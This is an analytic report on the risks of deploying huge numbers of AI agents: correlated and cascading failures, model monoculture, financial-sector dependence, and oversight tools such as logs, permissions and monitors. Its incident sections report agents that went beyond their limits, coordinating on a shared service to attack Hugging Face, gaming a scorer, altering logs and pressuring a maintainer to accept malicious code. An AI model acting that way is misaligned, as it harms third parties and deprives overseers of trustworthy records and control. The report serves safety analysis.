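Defenders can't patch people against fraud and manipulation the way they patch software. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Interrupting scams may work better than teaching people to recognise them. Since 2024, the FBI has contacted more than 8,000 people in the middle of cryptocurrency investment scams, and it estimates that this saved them over $500 million, or about $60,000 each. Agents called and emailed these victims, which makes sense when someone is about to lose $60,000 but would cost too much for millions of people losing $50 each.

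## Correlated and cascading failures

The expected number of accidents in a mass deployment depends on how many agents run, how much they do and how often they fail. Whether the failures happen one at a time or all at once does not change that number, but it often determines how much harm they do. A bank whose agents wrongly block 1,000 accounts a day can hire enough staff to unblock them, but the same staff could not cope if the whole year's 365,000 wrongful blocks happened on one day.

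In a correlated failure, many instances fail together because of something they share, such as a model, update or provider. In a cascading failure, one system's wrong output becomes another system's input, so the failure spreads. Both can happen without further gains in capability, so a plateau would not prevent them.

### Why shared errors do not average out

Suppose N instances each do one task a day, and each fails with probability p. Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two instances, which is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the two always fail together. The share of instances that fail on a given day then has the variance

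p(1 − p) × [(1 − r)/N + r].

The first term in the square brackets shrinks as N grows, but the second does not.

A million instances that each have a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day will average 1,000 failures a day, whether or not the failures are correlated. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 32, so the total falls between 900 and 1,100 on almost every day. If the correlation between any two instances' failures is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 3,160, a hundred times larger. A correlation that small would be very hard to notice in tests on a few copies.

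Adding more instances does not average out correlated errors. With 100 million instances, the standard deviation of the number of errors would be about 0.3% of the average if the instances were independent, but more than three times the average if the correlation between their errors (r) were 0.01. A million instances with this correlation average out errors only about as well as 100 independent ones.

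Since the number of failures can't fall below zero, a standard deviation of three times the average has to come from occasional very bad days. For example, there might be no failures on ten days out of eleven and 11,000 on the other. Or about 990 instances might fail on every ordinary day and all million might fail together once in 100,000 days. Both patterns have an average of about 1,000 failures a day and a correlation of about 0.01, so an operator who knew only p and r could not tell them apart.

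If each failure costs $1,000, the expected cost is $1 million a day in every case, but an insurer would need very different reserves. An insurer covering independent failures could charge slightly more than the expected cost and almost never pay out more than $1.1 million in a day. In the first correlated pattern, it would owe $11 million on a bad day, which it could cover with some reserves. In the second, it would eventually owe $1 billion in a single day, or nearly three years of premiums.

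The same applies to checking work by repetition. Suppose a single instance has a one in a thousand chance of failing at a task. If three instances do the task independently and the majority answer is used, the chance that at least two of them fail is about three in a million. If all three always fail together, for the same reason, the chance is still one in a thousand.

### Causes that many instances share

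The most obvious shared cause of failure is the model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes a hypothetical fraud detection system with five specialised agents, all adapted from one base model. Fraudsters find wording that the base model misreads. All five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Reid and colleagues think organisations normally use one base model throughout a system, since maintaining several costs more and loses the benefits of standardisation.

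Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies can give different answers, but this randomness provides little protection against a misconception in the model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates. In its main data set, the errors in two separate answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Retraining may not help much either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two models trained to judge other models' answers, using the same base model and procedure but different random starting points. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models in the same test.

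Rival companies' models can share errors because they learn from similar data. Many developers train on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so a false claim that many websites repeat can appear in models whose developers have never worked together. Many of these developers also use human feedback in similar ways. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that vendors sometimes adapt or copy from a common base model and test against the same benchmarks.

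A faulty update can reach all of a provider's customers at once. Even an update that doesn't make a model worse on average can cause trouble, because agents that worked well together may stop doing so when one of them changes, so Reid and colleagues advise retesting any updated agent. The fault may also be hard to see. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, describes "silent degradation", in which a model keeps answering on time and in the expected format but is wrong more often. A monitor that only checks whether the service is running won't detect this. In a plateau, developers would have fewer major upgrades to release, but competition on price would still give them a reason to replace a model with a cheaper version.

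A malicious input that works on one copy of a model may work on all of them. An attacker can develop it privately, failing as often as necessary, and then place it in a web page or document that thousands of agents will read, without repeating the search for each one. A plateau gives attackers years to search an unchanged model and gives developers the same time to fix what they find, but the fixes may never reach open-weight copies on other people's computers.

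An outage can stop a provider's customers from working even if the model never gives a wrong answer. Many organisations don't know how much they depend on one provider. Shelby gives the example of a financial firm that uses the same outside model for customer service, internal tools and checking new customers' documents. Each use may be fairly unimportant, but an outage stops them all at once. If many firms share a backup provider, that provider may lack the capacity to take them all at the same time.

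### When a better shared system makes everyone worse off

Monoculture, the reliance of many users or institutions on one model or a few similar ones, can do harm even when nothing goes wrong, unlike the causes above. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

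Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions explained below, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than human evaluators and that two hiring firms will both rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people if both kept their human evaluators.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's human evaluator finds the true order half the time and otherwise produces a random one, independently of the other's. The algorithm finds the true order 53% of the time and otherwise produces a random one, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

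| The firm uses | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A human | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| The algorithm | 64.7 | 63.3 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 63.3 each, less than the 63.5 they would have got with human evaluators. The loss falls on whichever firm chooses second. With the shared algorithm, it hires the second candidate on the list, who is worth 50 on average, compared with 52.1 for the top remaining candidate on a separate human evaluator's ranking. If the first firm has missed the best candidate, a fresh ranking gives the second firm another chance to find them. The first firm gains 1.5 from the algorithm's accuracy, less than the 2.1 the second firm loses.

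The proof assumes the same two effects. At equal accuracy, the second firm must do better with an independent ranking than with the shared one. It must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because the rival then leaves better candidates behind. If an algorithm starts out as accurate as the human evaluators and gradually improves, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or with its own human evaluator. But the firm would do better if both firms used humans. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, both firms adopt it and end up worse off than if both had used humans.

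In the invented example, the loss is only about half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) extends the model to any number of firms and sources of advice. It proves that the best possible total is never more than twice what the firms achieve when each acts in its own interest. The paper calls this reassuring, although the firms could still lose up to half of the best possible total. The proof assumes that each source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If the advice is biased enough, there is no limit on how many times larger the best possible total can be than what the firms achieve.

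Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves as many people without work as separate algorithms do. They accept that separate algorithms bring in more information, but argue that a single system could combine them. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of all the firms' estimates hired slightly better people than firms that each used their own. Firms that shared an ordinary algorithm did worst. Hedden and Raghavan aren't sure anyone could build the combined system in practice, because somebody would have to collect the separate information. They also think a shared system may never discover good candidates that it wrongly ignores.

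This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture must make ordinary decisions much worse, but a weaker one to worries about accidents. In hiring, a candidate whom one firm overlooks is still available to the next, and the fixed number of jobs limits the damage. But nobody else benefits when a million agents delete the wrong files on the same day.

### How often different models make the same mistake

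Spreading instances among several companies would solve much of the problem if rival models failed independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest measurement of whether they do, compared multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the second, where questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

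Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for company and architecture. If a plateau leaves many developers with similarly strong models, those models may therefore fail in more similar ways than a mix of strong and weak models would.

Using random choice as the baseline overstates how much models fail together, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to correct for this with 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting a question's wrong answers were, then measured how much more the pair failed together than that would predict. On a scale where 0 is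 chance and 1 is the maximum, the average was 0.167 for pairs that wrote most similarly and 0.086 for pairs that wrote least similarly, which looks much less alarming than 60%.

But this correction removes too much when the concern is risk to society. If all 38 models tend to give the same wrong answer, Tieman and Markou's method counts the agreement as chance, even though every institution that relies on one of those models would still make the same mistake.

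Different models' numerical estimates and forecasts also tend to miss in the same direction. In the study of rough estimates, answers from different small models had an error correlation of 0.59. By the variance formula, averaging 30 such answers is only as good as averaging 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The figures for people come from separate research, so the comparison is only rough.

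These correlations vary a lot with the task. Claude and Gemini had an error correlation of 0.74 in the forecasting study but only 0.12 in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 tasks. Eight other models in that study had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. To find out whether two models are different enough, a company has to measure their errors on the work it wants them to do rather than rely on published figures.

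Even an accurate pairwise correlation can miss the worst cases, as the two patterns with r at 0.01 showed. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly lie between 3% and 8%. Faulty answer keys could also make every model seem to fail a problem, and Chen had already replaced a grading program that marked some correct answers wrong. Independently of these results, Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all models fail together.

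None of these numbers should be used directly as r in the formula for a million working agents. Chen found an average correlation of 0.38 to 0.46 between models' right and wrong answers, but all the models were answering the same questions, and hard questions are hard for most of them. Agents doing different jobs, such as booking flights, writing software and answering complaints, have less in common. Their r could be close to zero on an ordinary day and then jump if all of them read the same malicious message. Researchers have measured shared errors on test questions much better than shared accidents among deployed agents.

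Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation illustrates the effect shared errors can have when tasks are alike. Twenty firms used randomly chosen models to rank the same applicants, and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected from independent random rankings. Some of those 20% were presumably unsuitable, so the gap overstates the unfairness, but it does show that applying to 20 firms gave applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances.

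### How one wrong output spreads

A correlated failure needs a cause that reaches many systems directly, while a cascade can start with one error in one agent. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical supply chain in which a forecasting agent misreads a chart and reports expected demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 and pays extra for fast delivery. The planning agent sees both the forecast and the orders, so it moves workers from other products and books overtime. The logistics agent then reserves trucks and warehouses in three states. By the time a manager notices, the company has committed millions of dollars.

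Each agent after the first does its job correctly on the information it has. The mistake also becomes more believable as it passes between agents, because the planning agent receives a forecast and a matching order that look like two pieces of evidence but come from the same misread chart. Reid and colleagues argue that a human coworker would probably question such a figure, whereas current agents tend to accept what another agent gives them.

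Checks along the chain help only if they catch different mistakes. Suppose each of the three later agents has a 50% chance of noticing the error. The error gets through 12.5% of the time if those chances are independent, but 50% of the time if all three agents run on one model and notice exactly the same errors. Correlation therefore makes cascades worse, and it also makes monitors less effective when they share blind spots with the agents they watch.

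Reid and colleagues list six ways a group of agents can fail: cascades, monoculture, misunderstandings between agents, conformity, failure to anticipate what other agents know or will do, and conflicting goals. Misunderstandings can start a cascade without anyone being wrong. In one of their examples, an agent running a power grid reports that a damaged substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. A communications agent takes this to mean the substation works normally and tells the public to resume using power. The surge in demand causes a second, worse blackout.

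Conformity differs from monoculture because it develops while the agents interact. One agent states a weak claim confidently, another agrees, and each agreement puts more pressure on the rest to agree. A plan can also fail because agents don't anticipate what the others will do, even if they all have the right facts. Reid and colleagues imagine a shop where one agent orders large numbers of games consoles because demand is rising, while another raises their price by 250% for the same reason. Nobody wants the consoles at the new price, and the shop is left with a full warehouse. Conflicting goals can cause trouble even among agents that understand one another well, for example when several compete for the same budget.

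These examples are invented, and in each one a single organisation controls every agent involved. In mass deployment, a wrong output could pass from a supplier's agent to a manufacturer's and then to a bank's. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developer knows a model's weaknesses, the user knows what the model is for, and no one in the supply chain sees the whole system. It may be unclear who should stop such a cascade, or whether anyone could. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) adds that it may not be possible to deduce a whole system's behaviour from that of its parts, so testing each company's agents separately would not be enough.

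Conventional software has already produced cascades of this kind. In October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services' data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, messaging apps and many other services. In its public account, Amazon attributed the outage to conventional automation and mentioned no AI model. Three copies of a program maintained the network addresses of an important database, so that the others could continue if one failed. One copy, which was running slowly, replaced a new list of addresses with an old one, and a second copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date. This left the database without an address, so other systems could not reach it.

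Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the failure had already spread. The system that starts new virtual servers relied on the database and had lost track of its machines. When the database returned, that system stalled under the backlog. New servers then started before their network settings arrived, and automatic health checks removed working capacity by mistake. Amazon took more than 14 hours to restore normal service. The extra copies of the program, meant to make the system more reliable, had helped cause the first fault.

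### Relying on a few providers

Banks and insurers are a useful test case for how regulators might handle shared dependence on AI, because financial regulators already ask what happens when a supplier fails. By late 2024, about three quarters of British financial firms used AI, according to a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority that Shelby cites. General-purpose models accounted for about a sixth of the uses.

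British firms must identify their important services, decide how much disruption to each would be tolerable and show that they can stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. The rules cover AI that supports these services, but a firm can only manage its own dependence on a model. It can't see how many competitors rely on the same model, or stop them from doing so.

The UK's regime for critical third parties addresses this problem. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority published joint rules for such suppliers in November 2024. The European Union has a similar oversight system under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. When Shelby wrote in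 July 2026, the Treasury had not yet designated any large AI or cloud providers, though observers expected it to.

This approach suits a plateau well because it depends on how much the financial system relies on a provider, not on how capable the provider's model is. But a limit on downtime isn't breached when a model keeps running and makes worse decisions. Shelby proposes that firms also decide in advance how many wrong answers count as a failure. That is difficult when a firm reaches the model through an outside provider that may change it without notice. The regime also excludes suppliers that matter to hospitals or logistics but not to finance.

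Shelby's most practical point is that a written plan for providing a service when the AI fails is useless if nobody can carry it out. A firm with an AI customer-service assistant can fall back on its call centre only while it still employs enough people who know the work. If a bank replaces the rules-based program that checks payments with an AI model and then deletes the old program, it may have no fallback.

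This problem gets worse during a long plateau. In the first year, most employees remember how they did the work before. After ten years of reliable AI, many of them will have left, and firms will be tempted to cut the rest. Keeping a fallback means paying for staff who seem unnecessary almost every day. Regular drills add to the cost because they interrupt normal work, but without them a firm may discover during an outage that its fallback no longer exists.

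### Slower updates, automatic limits and mixed models

Staged updates are probably the cheapest protection against a common fault in a new version. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the provider first gives it to 1% of a million instances, each doing one task a day. Those 10,000 instances should have about 20 failures a day instead of 10. The old version would rarely produce that many by chance, so the provider has a good chance of noticing the fault within a day or two, while the other 990,000 instances still run the old version.

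Limited trials are much less likely to catch rare failures. In a trial of 10,000 instances each doing one task a day, a fault that causes a disaster once in a million tasks would take about 100 days to appear once. A malicious input that nobody has tried yet would not appear at all. Slow updates also leave known security flaws open for longer. During a plateau, however, customers lose little by waiting a few more weeks for a barely better version, so providers could run longer trials for everything except urgent fixes.

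Circuit breakers, which are automatic rules that stop an activity when some measure passes a limit, can interrupt cascades. In the supply-chain example, a rule that blocked any order more than three times the usual size could have stopped the error at the purchasing agent, before the factory changed its schedule. Such a rule can catch a wrong number without identifying the cause of the error, so it need not share the model's blind spots.

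A circuit breaker's limit has to be low enough to stop real errors and high enough to allow unusual but legitimate orders. If it is too strict, employees will approve every exception without reviewing it. Circuit breakers can also cause correlated failures. If thousands of agents stop trading or shipping because they all exceed the same limit, the stoppage may do more damage than the error, and an attacker could trigger it. Amazon's health checks had a similar effect when they took working servers out of service. The company later announced a limit on how much capacity such checks could remove at once.

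Using several providers is much more effective against outages than against errors. If a provider is unavailable 0.1% of the time, its customers lose nearly nine hours of service a year. With two such providers that fail independently, both are down at the same time for about half a minute a year. The customer has to test its software with both, avoid features that only one offers and make sure that the two don't rely on the same cloud data centres. For an important service, this work will often be worth the money.

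The case for mixing models to reduce errors is more doubtful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting didn't identify which one. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Chen also found that combining models rarely worked better than using the best one alone on tasks with checkable answers.

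Results for software are more encouraging. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ron and colleagues had agents write three versions of a program and used the majority result, which cut average failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues also improved reliability by combining models, but the gain was less than half of what it would have been if the models' errors were independent. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the instructions. Whether two models come from different companies is a poor guide to how much their errors will differ. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a larger Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

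The variance formula shows when mixing models is worthwhile. Suppose an operator has the million instances with a 0.1% failure rate and r at 0.01, and moves half of them to a second model. This example assumes, very optimistically, that the two models' failures are unrelated. If the second model is equally reliable, the average stays at 1,000 failures a day and the standard deviation falls from 3,160 to about 2,240. If it fails twice as often, the average rises to 1,500 and the standard deviation falls only to about 2,740. Most operators would reject the less reliable model, because replacing a well-tested model with a worse one adds failures every day and brings only a fairly small reduction in bad days.

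Mixing two models looks better if the main fear is a fault that disables every copy of one model, since half the instances would then keep working. The operator of an electricity grid or payment system might reasonably accept 500 more small failures a day to avoid a complete stop, though an equally good second model would give the same protection without the extra failures. While the best models keep improving quickly, such a model may not exist, because the second-best one is often months behind. In a plateau, rivals have time to catch up, so mixing adds fewer failures. But Kim and colleagues' results suggest that as the models become equally good, they also make more of the same mistakes. Mixing would then protect mainly against outages, faulty updates and attacks that work on only one model.

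## Overseeing very large numbers of agents

Before releasing a model, a developer usually runs it on thousands of test tasks and looks for bad behaviour. Even if the model passes every test, it may still misbehave many times a day once customers start 100 million runs a day. If an agent misbehaves in a share f of its runs, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − f)ⁿ, which stays above 5% as long as f is below about 3/n. An agent that passes 10,000 tests could therefore still misbehave in nearly 3 of every 10,000 runs, or almost 30,000 runs a day.

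Running more tests would lower that figure, but the developer would still be testing agents before they interact with their users or one another. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that instances of one model have different users, tools and memories, so they may behave differently. As Reid and colleagues stress, agents that are each safe alone may also be unsafe together, for example because of cascades or unplanned coordination.

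Coordination matters especially in a plateau because a group of agents may manage tasks that none of its members can manage alone. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the example of a financial report. One agent searches for company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them with code, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. Tomašev and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task people routinely do) might first appear in a network like this rather than in one model. It could appear suddenly if somebody introduced better software for dividing up the work.

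If Tomašev and colleagues are right, single models could stop improving while groups of them kept getting more capable. They suggest testing this hypothesis by tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can solve but individual agents cannot. They also cite a 2025 work by Hammond and colleagues on the risk that agents will collude or fail to coordinate.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can break into software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They found traces of one another in an internal service that supplied software to all of them. On 8 July, one agent left a request for help there, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the service as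 a message board.

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees and a contractor from the safety organisation Redwood Research prepared during six days at OpenAI. The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents.

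METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours, but they assumed from a research paper about the test that the scorer would also check how they had got each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

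The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and into a user's account at another service.

Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent then treated the message as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

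If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents ever used the board. But METR found that over 90% of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began quickly joined in. OpenAI says 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had ever solved, so the board attracted agents that were already failing. The high rate may therefore partly reflect which agents found the board, not only what they read there. Either way, testing agents in isolation would have given a very poor estimate of how the group would behave.

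The incident is moderate evidence for Tomašev and colleagues' hypothesis. METR thought the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. However, the group never found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

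AISI's *Incident Report* describes a smaller case from the same month. AISI gave agents using seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

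In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. An agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. So even agents that don't run at the same time can coordinate if they can reach the same website. AISI has found no real-world harm from these incidents.

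It would be absurd to forecast about 8 million bad runs a day by applying the rate of 10 in 122 to 100 million daily runs. AISI had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The task itself was an attack, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. The runs were also not independent, since some agents built on what others had left. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

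OpenAI has published one estimate of how much normal safeguards help. When it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI's technical report attributes the software to ChatGPT in one passage and to Codex, the company's coding agent, in another. Dividing AISI's rate by 100 would not make sense, because the models and tasks were different.

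Deployment can also be harder than a test. Deployed agents encounter hostile web pages and other companies' agents, and some operators remove the safeguards. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the message board. Some of those agents had far more reasoning time than OpenAI's public products allow, but if computing gets cheaper during a plateau, ordinary customers will also be able to afford longer runs, which could raise the failure rate even if the model doesn't change.

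### Finding one bad run in 100,000

Suppose that a share f of runs misbehaves and that a reviewer who reads a bad run recognises it with probability d. Any randomly chosen run then leads to a catch with probability fd, so the chance of catching at least one bad run in a sample of n is

1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ.

If 1 in 100,000 runs is bad and reviewers recognize half of the bad runs they read, reading 100,000 runs gives them about a 39% chance of catching at least one. They would probably find nothing, even though 100 million runs a day would contain about 1,000 bad ones. To have a 95% chance of catching one, they would need to read about 600,000 runs. At five minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 people working for a year.

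Reading 100,000 runs every day for a week would raise the chance of finding at least one bad run to 97%. On average, the reviewers would find three or four of the roughly 7,000 bad runs that took place that week. Operators can learn from sampling that a problem exists, but it prevents hardly any of the harm.

The formula assumes that bad runs are scattered evenly, which they were not in July. Suppose instead that agents behave perfectly on 99 days out of 100 and that one run in 1,000 goes wrong on the remaining day. The average is still 1 in 100,000. Reviewers would find no bad runs for months, then about 50 in one day's sample, after 100,000 had happened.

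A plateau makes sampling more useful in one respect. If a model stays in service for five years, an operator can combine each year's samples and eventually measure quite rare failures. The samples remain comparable only if customers keep using the model for similar work and with similar tools, so the operator should record the work and tools too.

Nobody can read everything that very large numbers of agents produce, so most proposals for overseeing them rely on arrangements outside the model. Chan and colleagues call these arrangements agent infrastructure and compare them to traffic lights and speed cameras, whereas training the model is like teaching people to drive.

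### Agent identifiers

In Chan and colleagues' scheme, an agent identifier marks a particular instance of an agent, somewhat as a number plate marks a car. It links to information about that instance, such as the tools it can use, how much autonomy its operator has authorised and any certificates it holds. A separate step, identity binding, connects the agent to a person or company that can be held accountable for it. A website can use the identifier to decide whether to deal with the agent, and a court can use it to find out who is responsible.

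Identifiers are of little use until many services recognise them. Chan and colleagues also note that software can strip identifying data from a message. Credentials can also be stolen. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used access credentials that its users had accidentally exposed on the internet, so a system that trusted credentials would have blamed the users. Inside OpenAI, many workloads used a single credential for the service that became the message board, so it could not show which agent did what. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July.

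The privacy objection is serious because, if people use agents to book medical appointments, manage money and write to friends, a register linking every agent to its owner would record much of their private lives. Chan and colleagues reply that binding an identity to an agent need not make it public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for legal action, or a credential could show that a real person is responsible without identifying them. These measures would keep people's identities from the websites they use, but would not protect them from an intermediary that leaks its records or a government that widens the grounds for access.

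*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace a suspicious agent to its owner's account without a universal register. An investigator places distinctive text where the agent will read it, and the company that runs the model searches its records for that text. In the paper's experiments, detection was nearly perfect when the owner was not trying to hide. The researchers used markers based on meaning, which survive rewording, for owners who were trying to hide. The method exposes fewer people than a register does because investigators look for one agent at a time, but the company must still keep searchable records of what its customers' agents read.

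### Activity logs

A useful log records what an agent was asked to do, which model version it used, what it read, which tools it called and what they returned. If the agent can change the log, the log is much less reliable as evidence. In July, agents put a lot of effort into changing their logs, mainly to fool the scorer. METR found altered tool outputs in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it studied (about 7%). The alterations it saw were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

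OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, stating in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding, because METR found the false outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The discrepancy may be partly because the agents' preparations remained visible in the same transcripts, so a careful reader could still tell that something was wrong. The safest arrangement is for a separate system that the agent cannot reach to record each action as it happens.

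Even an accurate log must be read to be useful. The METR investigators had far more text than three people could read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although the total also covers experiments and sorting the messages. These runs were exceptionally long, and reading an ordinary one would cost much less. But even at one cent per run, reading 100 million runs a day would cost $1 million daily.

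Logs of ordinary agents also contain their users' letters, bank details and medical questions. An operator could keep a list of actions for years and delete the rest after a few weeks, unless somebody reports a problem. Investigators would then have less detail about harms discovered later. That may be acceptable for a personal assistant, but the operator has a better case for keeping everything if the agent controls a company's payments.

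### Limited permissions

An operator can also limit what an agent can do, for example by letting it read a calendar but not send email, or spend up to $200 a day. Unlike logs, a limit works before any harm occurs, and nobody has to recognise bad behaviour first. If 1,000 agents go wrong in a day and each can spend at most $200, they can lose no more than $200,000 in total. Chan and colleagues note that tools for intervening in an agent's actions or undoing them are useful even if few other organisations adopt them, which is a considerable advantage over identifiers.

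Limits on single agents do not necessarily limit a group. A thousand agents that may each send 50 messages a day can together send 50,000 to one person. In July, an ordinary permission to install software gave agents access to a shared service, which they used to talk to one another and eventually to get onto the internet. Operators therefore also need limits on what their agents may do together and on the services that connect them.

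Tomašev and colleagues go further and propose that agents trade and cooperate in a market separated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, with people checking outputs before they affect the outside world. This would contain a lot of harm, but it would also remove much of the reason for mass deployment, since a person who has to approve every action could soon become the slowest part of the system. A compromise would be to require approval only for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

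Permissions also tend to grow, because customers find refusals annoying and give their agents wider access than the work needs. AISI admits that it accepted the risk of giving agents internet access when models were weaker, and did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved. In a plateau, a limit that was safe for last year's model would probably still be safe for this year's, so operators would mainly have to watch for new tools and connections.

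### Automated monitoring

A monitor is usually another AI model that reads an agent's actions, and often its chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working through a task. When something looks wrong, the monitor can block the action or alert a person. OpenAI had such monitors in July but was not running them on the evaluations involved. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI used the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the claim shows little about how they would handle unfamiliar behaviour.

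At 100 million runs a day, false alarms become the main difficulty. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags one good run in 1,000. With 1,000 bad runs a day, it raises 900 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the operator needs around 2,100 people working eight-hour days, and fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. People who see that many false alarms are likely to start dismissing them without looking.

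The operator could instead pause each flagged run and check it later. At the false-alarm rate above, this would interrupt only 0.1% of good runs. A customer waiting for a holiday booking will hardly mind the delay, but a hospital waiting for a prescription check might. For its most severe internal alerts, OpenAI similarly expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

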